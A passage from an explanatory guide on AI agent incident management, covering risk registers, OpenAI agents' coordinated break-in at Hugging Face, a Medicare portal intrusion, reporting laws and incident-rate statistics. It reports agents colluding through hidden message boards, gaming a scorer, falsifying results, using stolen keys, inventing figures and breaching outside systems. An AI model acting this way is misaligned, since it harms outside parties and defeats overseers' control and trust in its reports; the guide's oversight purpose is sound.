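The investigator then searches for the same pattern in other agents. Two of the firm's other agents write to outsiders and keep notes. One of them, which books travel, had saved a similar note and twice tried to open hotel contracts, but its account did not have permission to read them. Because of this near miss, the new register entry must cover both agents.

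Three questions then settle whether the risk was existing, unanticipated or emergent:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Did the register contain this cause and harm before the incident? | The risk was existing. Find out why the response failed, repair it and rate the risk again | Open a new entry |
| Could the firm have learnt of it from research, suppliers or public incident records? | Improve the search for known risks | Put more effort into noticing unexplained behaviour |
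| Would the agent have done this on launch day, with its original model, tools and memory? | Add the case to the tests before launch | The risk is emergent. Find what changed, and make similar changes trigger a review |

If the firm added the risk to the register after launch but before the incident, the risk was unanticipated at deployment but known by the time of the incident. The firm should therefore ask why its response to the risk failed.

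The trading firm already has an entry for leaked prices, which it opened after a supplier complained. That entry attributes the leak to the agent having two suppliers' quotes in the same run. The new leaks came from prices the agent had collected and saved weeks earlier, so the old safeguards would not have caught them. This risk is unanticipated because nobody had recorded this cause, and emergent because the agent had no saved prices at launch.

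The keeper opens an entry: "The agent collects confidential prices in its notes and uses them to negotiate." The firm deletes the saved prices, bars the agent from storing contract terms, and holds any email that contains such terms until a person has read it. The warning sign is a new note about bargaining. The keeper closes the September observation with a link to this entry.

Before the agent may send email again, the investigator replays the ten messages to check that the new hold would have stopped them. She also tries variations, such as "about 8% below your offer" in place of the price. If the hold misses these, the entry has to include the remaining risk and who accepted it.

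### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers use with stronger safeguards.

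OpenAI reconstructed the events in a technical report, with help from outside advisers:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training begin leaving notes for one another in a shared software store. An internal team observes this and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the agents' message board. On-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
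| 5 July | After an outage, responders discover that agents have gained control of the store. They take it offline and preserve its contents |
| 7 July | Evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stolen credentials, which Hugging Face recognises from its own investigation |

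OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. On 5 July, responders preserved evidence, revoked credentials and fixed the weaknesses they had found. But the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. The repairs blocked particular routes but did not change the agents' tendency to cooperate in getting around limits, and a new message board appeared the day after testing resumed.

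METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out a joint investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators learnt in six days at OpenAI's offices. They studied how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, but did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards or response were adequate.

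Investigators found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly 10% of all assignments during its active periods. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

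Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' main motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to break into by the permitted method, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The agents already had a way to produce the right answers, but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them.

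OpenAI's account puts more weight on the agents' expectation that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks, but the two accounts are compatible. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, lists the search for particular solutions among the agents' less important reasons. He adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, though many tried to deceive the scorer.

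### What limited the outside investigation

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts Wijk and colleagues read date from 7 July or later. The training in which the message boards first appeared was out of scope. Wijk and colleagues also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, so their work does not confirm its account of the missed warnings. METR had earlier proposed that independent investigators examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that such a full investigation could take weeks or months.

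Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident, so they relied on data that OpenAI's staff extracted for them. They first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196, which led them to expand and revise their findings considerably. A deployer that asks a supplier for logs should request all runs from the period, because a set chosen for suspicious content can't show how most agents behaved.

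OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the outside report, and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They accepted free computing credits but no payment. They also disclose that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction.

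Wijk and colleagues estimate that their evidence covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded results. All the falsifications the researchers found were small and obvious, but they can't rule out better-hidden ones.

There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. It made errors that they missed for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the explanations of why the agents acted as they did. According to National Law Review, the federal practices published two months later recommend having people verify the key facts and cross-checking with models from a different family.

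### Near misses

The events of June and early July did no known harm outside OpenAI, but they shared causes with the attack that followed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Near misses deserve the same treatment as incidents because they can have the same causes, and the outcome may depend only on chance, such as whether a warehouse clerk happens to query an order.

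Eurasia Review's opinion piece *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes July tests at the UK AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions against real projects or people in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no harm. The institute later described stronger network isolation and live monitoring. The agents had internet access and reduced safeguards, so the figures are not a failure rate for products in use.

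Eurasia Review suggests recording the agent's assignment and tools, what it did beyond them, the evidence, how people detected and contained it, any effects on outsiders, and the conditions for restarting. The record should separate what the agent did from theories about what it intended.

A firm can't investigate every near miss this thoroughly. Suppose the trading firm's safeguards refuse 3,000 actions a month. Most refusals have routine causes, such as a misspelt supplier name, and reading all 3,000 would take 300 hours. The firm can instead group them by tool, limit and type of action. If this produces 60 groups, reading two examples from each takes 12 hours.

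The firm should then fully investigate a few groups, giving priority to those in which:

- the damage would have been severe if the last safeguard had failed
- only one safeguard, or luck, prevented the harm
- no entry in the register explains the behaviour
- the number of cases is rising.

Three investigations of six hours each add 18 hours. Reading 30 of the remaining refusals at random takes another three hours and gives a 96% chance of seeing a problem that affects one in ten of them. The total is 33 hours. Since grouping can hide a single dangerous action among harmless ones, somebody should also read every refusal above a fixed value, such as €20,000. Accidents that only luck prevented won't appear among the refusals, so the firm depends on its staff to report them.

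### What the federal practices cover

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices, arranged in five stages: preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The practices centre on control incidents, in which an agent significantly oversteps its operator's limits without being instructed to. A near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

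National Law Review distinguishes a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target. Unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of machinery can all count as control incidents, even if no hacking is involved.

The definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection or by a trigger planted in the model, as well as harmful wrong answers that breach no limit. At NIST's workshop in May, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) had proposed two broader categories: attacks on AI systems, and harm from their misuse or malfunction. Control incidents cover only part of the second. NIST may fill some of the gap, since MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering adding a part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions to its general incident-response guide.

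A deployer can't tell whether the exclusion applies when an alert arrives. At 10:20 on 14 October, the trading firm's reviewer could not have known whether the agent had quoted the price because of its own note or because of a hidden command in a supplier's email. He had to save the evidence and limit the agent either way, and could decide whether it was a control incident once he knew the cause.

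The strongest criticism comes from TechRadar, which objects that the guidance is written mainly for those who train and test agents and overlooks those whose systems the agents enter. By its count, about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four AI developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. The practices tell a developer to revoke the credentials it controls, so an affected company has to find and cancel any access in its own systems. They also don't list identity and access records among the things to monitor, although that is where an outsider would probably see an agent's activity.

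The criticism is only partly fair, because under the practices, operators should notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised and share timelines and transcripts with that party's responders. But the practices include no procedure for the affected company to follow. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, has a self-check in which companies check whether their response plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they owe their customers. An affected company may have no contract with the developer responsible and no access to the agent's log, so it should make sure beforehand that its own records would be enough to start an investigation.

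## Reporting incidents to authorities and affected parties

A company may never learn that somebody else's agent has entered its systems unless the agent's developer tells it. Laws in the European Union, California and New York require developers to report some incidents to the authorities, mostly only when the harm is grave, but do not require them to tell the people affected. Affected parties otherwise depend on contracts, data protection law and the developer's goodwill to find out.

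### Who must report, and by when

These are the duties as the law stands in December 2026:

| Law | Who must report | Which events count | Deadline | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, and sometimes deployers | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
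| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents; under a voluntary code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
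| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | The same as in California | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The AI Act defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. High-risk systems include AI in certain products that already need a safety assessment, such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as education, hiring and the courts. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to keep collecting and analysing data on how the systems perform after sale.

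Both duties apply only to high-risk systems. The EU's rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them in July. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the rules will now apply from December 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2028 for products.

The most capable general-purpose models have separate rules, and the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover them. The Act does not specify how many days their providers have to report an incident, but the code of practice gives them two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

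California's law applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which few companies do. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of incident under the law. Three require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, doesn't require harm, but it must materially increase catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

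New York's original bill required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version adopts California's definition. The 72-hour deadline comes from the governor's office's announcement when she signed the bill in December 2025, before the legislature amended the law.

### Deployers that none of these laws cover

None of the four laws covers the trading firm's purchasing agent, because the firm doesn't train frontier models and buying office furniture is not a high-risk use. Most companies whose agents write software, book travel or answer routine customer questions are also not covered, so they would have no duty to report under these laws even if an agent deleted a customer's database.

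A company that deploys an agent for a high-risk job, such as screening job applicants, must tell the provider if it discovers a serious incident. If it can't reach the provider, for instance because nobody answers within 24 hours, the provider's reporting duties pass to the deployer, as the law firm Freshfields explains. A company that builds such an agent for itself is the provider from the start.

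Firms outside all four laws may still have to give notice under other laws or under their contracts. Under European data protection law, an organisation generally has 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator, whether an agent or an employee caused it. When the trading firm's agent disclosed confidential prices in ten emails, the firm should have called the affected suppliers first. Those suppliers might want to change a pending bid, and their contracts may well require the firm to tell them.

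### Preparing for a deadline of days

Under Article 73, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The outer limit is 15 days, and in some cases the count starts when the deployer learns of the incident, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*. The 15 days may therefore include time that a complaint spends with the deployer before it reaches the provider.

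Suppose the trading firm buys an agent to screen job applicants. In March 2028 a rejected applicant complains that it turns down everybody over 50. If that is true, the agent may have breached rules that protect fundamental rights. The firm can find out in time only if certain records already exist:

| What the report must explain | Where the firm finds it | What must be in place beforehand |
|---|---|---|
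| When the firm became aware | Complaint or alert | A time stamp, and a person who reads the inbox daily |
| Which system was involved | Agent inventory | Version, tools and the provider's emergency contact |
| What the agent did, and to whom | Activity log | Every screening decision, linked to an applicant |
| The likely cause | Change record and risk register | Dates of updates, and known causes of unfair rejection |
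| What the firm has done | Risk register | The safeguard, and when someone last checked it |

With these records, someone can compare rejection rates by age in an afternoon. If the firm had deleted the log's contents after 90 days, it would have no records to compare when it received a complaint about a decision in November. For high-risk systems, the Act requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

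The register also needs a field naming the authority that must be told, the deadline and the person who signs the report. Lawyers can easily spend a week deciding whether an event meets a legal definition, so they should decide this for the most likely events when the firm opens the entry.

The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that Article 73(5) allows providers to submit an incomplete initial report and send the rest later. It also notes that, during the investigation, the provider may not change the system in ways that could affect later analysis without telling the authorities. An engineer rushing to fix the agent could break this rule by accident. Suspending the agent and copying its memory and settings is therefore safer than rewriting its instructions.

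### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was not in customer use broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the agent was an experimental, internal-only model without the full safeguards of its public products, and that the access occurred during "internal training and evaluation". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that it happened during evaluation, which would make it a test, but the company's written account doesn't separate training from evaluation.

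The agent's task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament in November, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then discovered that the Medicare portal's server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without a password. The agent read internal files and settings and wrote a test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records.

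The warning took a long time to reach people who could act on it:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent enters the portal (still 18 June in the US) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after reviewing old runs because of the Hugging Face attack |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
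| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily sweep, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |

OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover the access and another four to tell anyone. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the response "was not good enough".

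The email probably went to that address because OpenAI treated the break-in like an ordinary software flaw. Under its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, OpenAI prefers to report weaknesses it finds in other people's software privately, through the recipient's usual security channel. Kwon said staff had seen the matter as technical and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*.

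But a report of a flaw prompts the recipient to check whether the flaw exists, rather than to search for an intruder as a report of a break-in would. The email described a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia spent its first days establishing that the vulnerability was real. A subject line such as "Our agent entered your server on 18 June" might have led staff to start by checking the logs.

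OpenAI also said in the email that it had found no evidence of the agent accessing credentials. Services Australia repeated this in a briefing for its minister. Then, in late September, OpenAI said that the agent had retrieved some credentials. The difference matters because a stolen password can be used until somebody changes it.

### Whether to wait for the facts

Kwon explained that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. This reasoning has some merit. A mistaken notice can send the recipient looking in the wrong place, and false alarms take staff time away from real ones. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a May workshop, warns against reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis. If news of a weakness gets out before anyone has fixed it, other attackers can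 use it.

But OpenAI waited four weeks, and its notice was still wrong about the credentials. The portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI recorded the break-in. If OpenAI had written within two days and the agency had reacted as quickly as it did, the portal would have gone offline almost four weeks sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach might never have been discovered without the email. An early warning also lets the recipient save its own logs before they expire.

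The danger of publicising a weakness before it is repaired is a much weaker reason to withhold a private warning from the one organisation that can fix it. It is usually best to tell that organisation at once, state what is still unknown, send corrections, and publish after the repair. Kwon said that OpenAI now notifies people even when it doesn't fully understand what happened. He said it told the New South Wales government about a later break-in within 48 hours, helped by new monitoring that raises an alarm during tests. This is only one case, reported by the company itself, but it suggests that the earlier delay was avoidable.

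A warning is worth sending if the recipient's expected savings exceed the cost of checking it. Suppose a supplier would spend €200 of staff time checking a warning from the trading firm, and would save €5,000 by learning of a genuine problem early. The chance that the warning is right then needs to be above 4% (200 ÷ 5,000). In practice the threshold should be somewhat higher, because people who receive many false alarms stop reading warnings.

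Organizations may also delay public disclosure for reasons other than safety. On 18 September, three days after the portal had gone offline, a Services Australia official planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. An investigation may need a few days without publicity. But the need to repair this portal no longer justified silence, and operators of similar systems couldn't check their own until they heard about the incident.

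### Incidents that fit no definition

None of the laws in the table would clearly have required OpenAI to report the Medicare break-in. Nobody died or was injured, no critical infrastructure broke down, and the agent wasn't known to have deceived its developer. Breaking into a statistics portal also seems unlikely to count as a catastrophic risk.

A second case shows the same gap. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a German wiki as a message board, apparently during internal work rather than for customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that the agents' use of the wiki doesn't clearly fit either category. OpenAI discussed the case publicly only after Reuters reported it.

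Critics of fixed definitions argue that lawmakers can list only the harms they have already thought of. The laws also cover near misses poorly. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU's definition excludes them and that no near-miss reporting system for AI is in wide use, although other high-risk industries routinely collect such reports. It is also unsettled whether ten leaked prices count as one incident or ten.

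Vague definitions also cause problems, because a developer can't tell when it has broken the law and a regulator can't prove it. The NIST workshop slides recommend defining reportable incidents precisely. Defining some incidents by what the agent did would make the law more precise without requiring lawmakers to predict every harm. For example, a rule covering any agent that enters another organisation's system without permission would have applied to the Medicare case from the first day, when nobody yet knew how much damage the agent had done. That rule would not have covered an agent's actions on a public wiki that anyone may edit, so the law would also need a general category for serious unexplained behaviour, perhaps with a longer deadline.

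Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome this. For now, affected companies there depend largely on voluntary notices, which the US federal practices of October 2026 also recommend.

### Sharing what others can use

Leading AI developers share some information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. According to the workshop slides, this covers exploitable flaws in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. An incident in which an agent breaks into a portal while looking up statistics doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, and ordinary deployers aren't part of the exchange. The forum also has no role in mandatory reporting.

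Deployers can learn about problems from what developers publish. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a voluntary scheme for reporting misalignment, its term for behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that any employee can flag a case, and that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify outsiders, have no fixed limit. The Medicare break-in would probably have been a complex case, so the scheme sets no deadline where an affected party most needs one. Fortune (2026) reports that some safety researchers doubt a voluntary scheme will do enough.

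Still, the six reports that OpenAI published with the scheme describe behavior that deployers can test for. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes one in which a model was asked for a company's earnings. The model searched for exposed access keys, used them without permission, and invented the figures when it still couldn't find them. In another, a model uploaded a file to the internet to have a source to cite. A deployer can give its own agent a question whose answer isn't publicly available and watch what it tries.

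Dixon and Frase (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, propose that incident reports have standard parts covering the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, those affected, and the circumstances. For agents, the technical data should include the model version, tools, permissions and memory, as well as which safeguards failed and which worked. The report should also give the number of runs examined and mark any statements that are still guesses. Faster reporting would also help, since most disclosures in the Agent Incident Ledger came late.

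The trading firm could write a useful report on its leaked prices without naming a supplier. The report would describe how a purchasing agent with email, archive access and a memory saved confidential prices and quoted them in ten emails over about three weeks. It would also include how often the agent disclosed a price in the investigator's tests, with and without the note about discounts. A company whose sales agent keeps notes on customers could then promptly run the same comparison on its own agent.

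## Telling whether a risk is growing

Other companies can learn what may go wrong from a report on ten leaked prices, but not whether it is going wrong more often. To find that out, a company has to compare its number of incidents with its exposure, the amount of use in which they could have occurred.

### Incidents per run and per step

Suppose the trading firm's refund agent, which handles customers' requests for their money back, gets a new model on 1 October. In September, the firm found four incidents in which the agent paid a refund that broke the firm's rules. In October, it found 12. The head of customer service sees that incidents have tripled, but the agent also did more work:

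| | September (old model) | October (new model) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20,000 | 25,000 | 1.25 times |
| Steps per run | 20 | 60 | 3 times |
| Total steps | 400,000 | 1,500,000 | 3.75 times |
| Incidents | 4 | 12 | 3 times |
| Incidents per 10,000 runs | 2.0 | 4.8 | 2.4 times |
| Incidents per 100,000 steps | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 times |

A manager who wants to know how likely a refund request is to go wrong needs the rate per run, which rose 2.4 times. An investigator who suspects that the new model is more careless can check the rate per step, which fell by a fifth. At September's rate per step, 25,000 runs of 60 steps would have produced 15 incidents, so longer runs could account for the whole rise in the rate per run. The staff who handle the incidents need the total, which tripled.

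The lower rate per step doesn't show that the agent is safer if it now takes 60 steps to do what it used to do in 20. But suppose the new model settles three returns per run and the old model settled one. The agent then handled 75,000 returns in October, and incidents per 10,000 returns fell from 2.0 to 1.6. The firm should therefore count completed tasks as well as runs and steps. It should also record the step at which each incident happened. If ten of the 12 came after step 40, limiting the length of runs might help more than going back to the old model.

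None of these rates measures severity. Four wrong refunds of €500 cost more than 12 of €20, so the firm should track the money lost alongside the number of incidents.

The comparison works only if the firm counts the same things in both months. It would fail if in October staff started recording refunds that were a few cents too high, or if the update changed how the software divides work into runs. Public databases can't support such a comparison, because nobody knows the total number of runs from which their records come.

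### How much of the rise could be chance

With only 16 incidents, one month can be worse than another by luck. October had 25,000 of the two months' 45,000 runs, so if the true rate per run did not change, each incident had a 56% chance of falling in October. On average, October would have about nine of them, and it would have at least 12 about 9% of the time.

This 9% means that an unchanged agent would produce a split at least this lopsided in about one comparison out of 11, not that the update has a 9% chance of being harmless. The change could plausibly be anything from a fall of about a quarter to a tenfold rise. If the firm compares all 40 of its agents this way every month, it should expect up to three or four results like this each month by chance alone.

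The same calculation per step shows no sign of a change. October had 79% of the steps, so if the rate per step had stayed the same, we would expect between 12 and 13 of the 16 incidents to fall in that month. The firm found 12.

Both calculations assume that incidents occur independently. Suppose that six of October's 12 came from a single faulty discount code on one afternoon. Counting those six as one event leaves seven events in October and four in September. If the rate had not changed, at least seven of these 11 events would fall in October about 41% of the time, so there is almost no evidence of a rise.

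The firm can act before it is certain. A suspicion is enough reason to lower the amount that the agent may refund without approval, because the change takes a few minutes and is easy to reverse. Going back to the old model takes more effort, so the firm needs better evidence before doing that.

### Whether the update caused it

Even a rise that chance can't explain may come from a change in the mix of requests rather than from the new model. Suppose that simple returns lead to an incident in 0.01% of runs, and that claims for damaged goods, which require the agent to judge photographs, lead to one in 0.1%. If damage claims grow from 10% to 40% of runs, the overall rate rises from 0.019% to 0.046%. That is also a 2.4-fold increase, although the agent has not become worse at either task. The firm can check by comparing the rates for each kind of request separately, but with 16 incidents, some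 kinds will have only one or two.

The firm can make a better comparison by running both models during the same weeks and assigning each request to one of them at random. Both models then face the same mix of customers, promotions and faulty tools. The supplier must keep the old version available, and the firm needs many runs. If the true rates were 2.0 and 4.8 per 10,000 runs, 50,000 runs of each version would give the firm only about a three-in-four chance of finding a difference that luck alone would produce less than 5% of the time. If the firm already suspects that the new model does more harm, it may be unwilling to expose half of its customers to that model. It could instead replay stored requests in a closed copy of its systems.

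### What a period without incidents can prove

Suppose the firm had tried the new model on 3,000 test requests before the update and seen no incidents. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 runs without an incident would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a rate of up to about 0.1% remains plausible. The firm expects 50,000 runs a month before Christmas, which at this rate would mean 50 incidents a month.

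Dividing three by the number of runs gives roughly the same bound for any long series of clean runs. The firm would need 15,000 clean runs to bring the bound down to September's rate of 0.02%, and 150,000 to show that it should expect no more than one incident in a month of 50,000 runs.

A test of 3,000 runs with no incidents also does little to tell the two models apart. Such a test would show no incidents 55% of the time at September's rate and 24% of the time at October's higher rate.

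The bound applies to future runs only if they resemble the past ones, with similar requests, customers, tools and permissions, and the same model. An update breaks this assumption because it may change how the agent behaves in situations that used to be safe. The firm should therefore start a new count after each update that could affect behaviour. Hsu and colleagues suggest a stricter option, in which approval lapses after a set number of days unless somebody renews it based on fresh information. Like reviews on fixed dates, this would also catch unreported changes.

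Frequent updates limit how much a firm can learn from its clean record. If the supplier changes the model every two weeks, an agent with 50,000 runs a month makes about 25,000 runs on each version, enough to bring the bound down to 0.012%. The purchasing agent, with 1,400 requests a month, makes about 700, so its bound never falls below 0.4%. Old evidence still has some value after an update, since most updates leave most behaviour unchanged. The firm can use the old rate as a first guess for the new version, but it shouldn't add the old clean runs to the new ones.

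### More harm or better detection

The firm knows only about the incidents it found. If it installed a better monitor in October, it might have found more incidents even if the agent caused no more than before.

The firm can estimate how many incidents it misses by staging some. During October, testers arrange 20 refunds that break the firm's rules, spread over ordinary working days. The money goes to an account the firm owns, so the refunds do no harm. The reviewers don't know which cases are staged. If they notice 12 of the 20, they are catching about 60%, so the 12 real incidents they found suggest a total of about 20 real incidents (12 ÷ 0.6).

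With only twenty tests, the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%, which puts the true number of incidents between about 15 and 31. The same correction applies when the firm finds no incidents. If it detects 60% of incidents and finds none in 3,000 runs, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 0.17%, or about 83 incidents a month at 50,000 runs a month.

If the detection rate was also 60% in September, the correction raises both months' totals by the same factor, and the rate per run still rises 2.4 times. But suppose testers had staged 20 events in September, before the new monitor, and reviewers had noticed only four, or 20%. The four real incidents found that month would then suggest a total of about 20. The estimated rate would have fallen from 10 to 8 per 10,000 runs, and better detection would explain the whole apparent rise. However, September's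 estimate would be very uncertain, with a plausible range of about 10 to 50 incidents.

A firm that staged no events in September can't stage them afterward. But if it kept the logs, it can apply October's monitor to September's runs and have the same reviewers check the new alerts. This makes the two months almost directly comparable, and it may uncover incidents that still need a response.

### Why real incidents may be harder to notice

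Testers usually stage the kinds of incident they already know about, and the monitors were built with the same knowledge. Testers also tend to stage clear breaches, such as a refund for twice the purchase price. A real incident might be less obvious, such as the agent accepting a doubtful photograph as evidence at the end of a long and otherwise reasonable conversation. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the test accounts.

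The estimate also depends on the mix of incidents. Suppose reviewers noticed nine of ten staged overpayments but only three of ten staged refunds to the wrong person. If the 12 real incidents were six of each kind, the estimate would be about seven overpayments and 20 misdirected refunds, for a total of 27 incidents instead of 20. The firm should therefore calculate a separate detection rate for each kind, and have someone who doesn't run the monitors design the staged incidents. The real incidents that took longest to discover are good models for new ones.

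Real incidents are in one respect easier to notice than staged ones, because a customer whose refund went to somebody else will probably complain. A staged test of internal monitors alone may therefore understate how many real incidents the firm eventually learns about.

Staged events can also test the people who approve an agent's actions. Hsu and colleagues recommend occasionally giving approvers a proposal containing a serious but harmless mistake, and blocking the action if they approve it. The share of these mistakes that approvers catch is better evidence of real control than a rule that requires approval. If they catch eight out of ten in March and three out of ten in September, the risk has grown even if the agent's proposals are no worse.

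### Checking the tracking itself

Three other measures help a firm to judge how well its tracking works. Here are invented figures for the refund agent:

| Measure | September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from incident to discovery | 19 days | 6 days |
| Incidents first noticed by customers or other outsiders | 3 of 4 | 3 of 12 |
| Incidents whose cause was already in the risk register | 3 of 4 | 7 of 12 |

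The firm found October's incidents sooner, and found most of them itself. Both changes suggest that detection improved, which probably explains part of the rise in incidents. But five of October's incidents had causes that nobody had recorded before, compared with one in September. The new model may fail in new ways, and the firm should spend more of its reading time looking for them.

Time to discovery looks too short for recent months, and incident counts look too low, because incidents that take longer to find are still missing from the data. By 10 November, the firm has had 70 days to find an incident from 1 September but only ten to find one from 31 October. To compare months fairly, the firm should count only the incidents it found within 30 days of their occurring, and close October's figures on 30 November.

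The share of incidents noticed by outsiders can fall because the firm's monitors improved or because the complaint form stopped working. If a high share of incidents have causes already in the register, the firm may have foreseen most of its risks, or its monitors may detect only the risks it foresaw. Checking how staff found each incident helps tell these apart. If random reading and complaints also turn up mostly causes already in the register, the register is probably good. With four incidents in a month, one more or fewer changes each share a lot, so a quarterly figure is more reliable.

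### Warning indicators with thresholds set in advance

Incidents are rare, so a firm that waits for enough of them to show a trend may learn of a growing risk only after a lot of harm. A warning indicator is something that happens more often than incidents and tends to change before they do. For example, the number of refunds that a safeguard refuses might rise from 200 in September to 400 in October, which is an increase from 10 to 16 per 1,000 runs. Chance would almost never produce such an increase, but it could well have produced the rise in incidents.

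For each indicator, the firm should decide beforehand which level calls for action and what that action is:

| Indicator | Usual level | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median steps per run | 20 | 30 | Rerun the test tasks and look for an unannounced change |
| Refusals per 1,000 runs | 10 | 15 | Read 50 refusals within two days |
| Planted mistakes that approvers catch | 8 of 10 | Below 6 of 10 | Change the approvers or give them fewer cases |
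| Incidents found per 25,000 runs | 5 | 10 | Halve the refund limit the same day |

The length of runs would have crossed its threshold on 1 October, weeks before anyone could have counted enough incidents to see a pattern.

Someone who sets a threshold after seeing the figures can always find a reason to place it just above them. The agent's owner could argue that 12 incidents are normal for a busy month. Hsu and colleagues therefore want minimum results set before testing begins, and they want failure to meet a critical minimum to block approval even if the agent does well on average.

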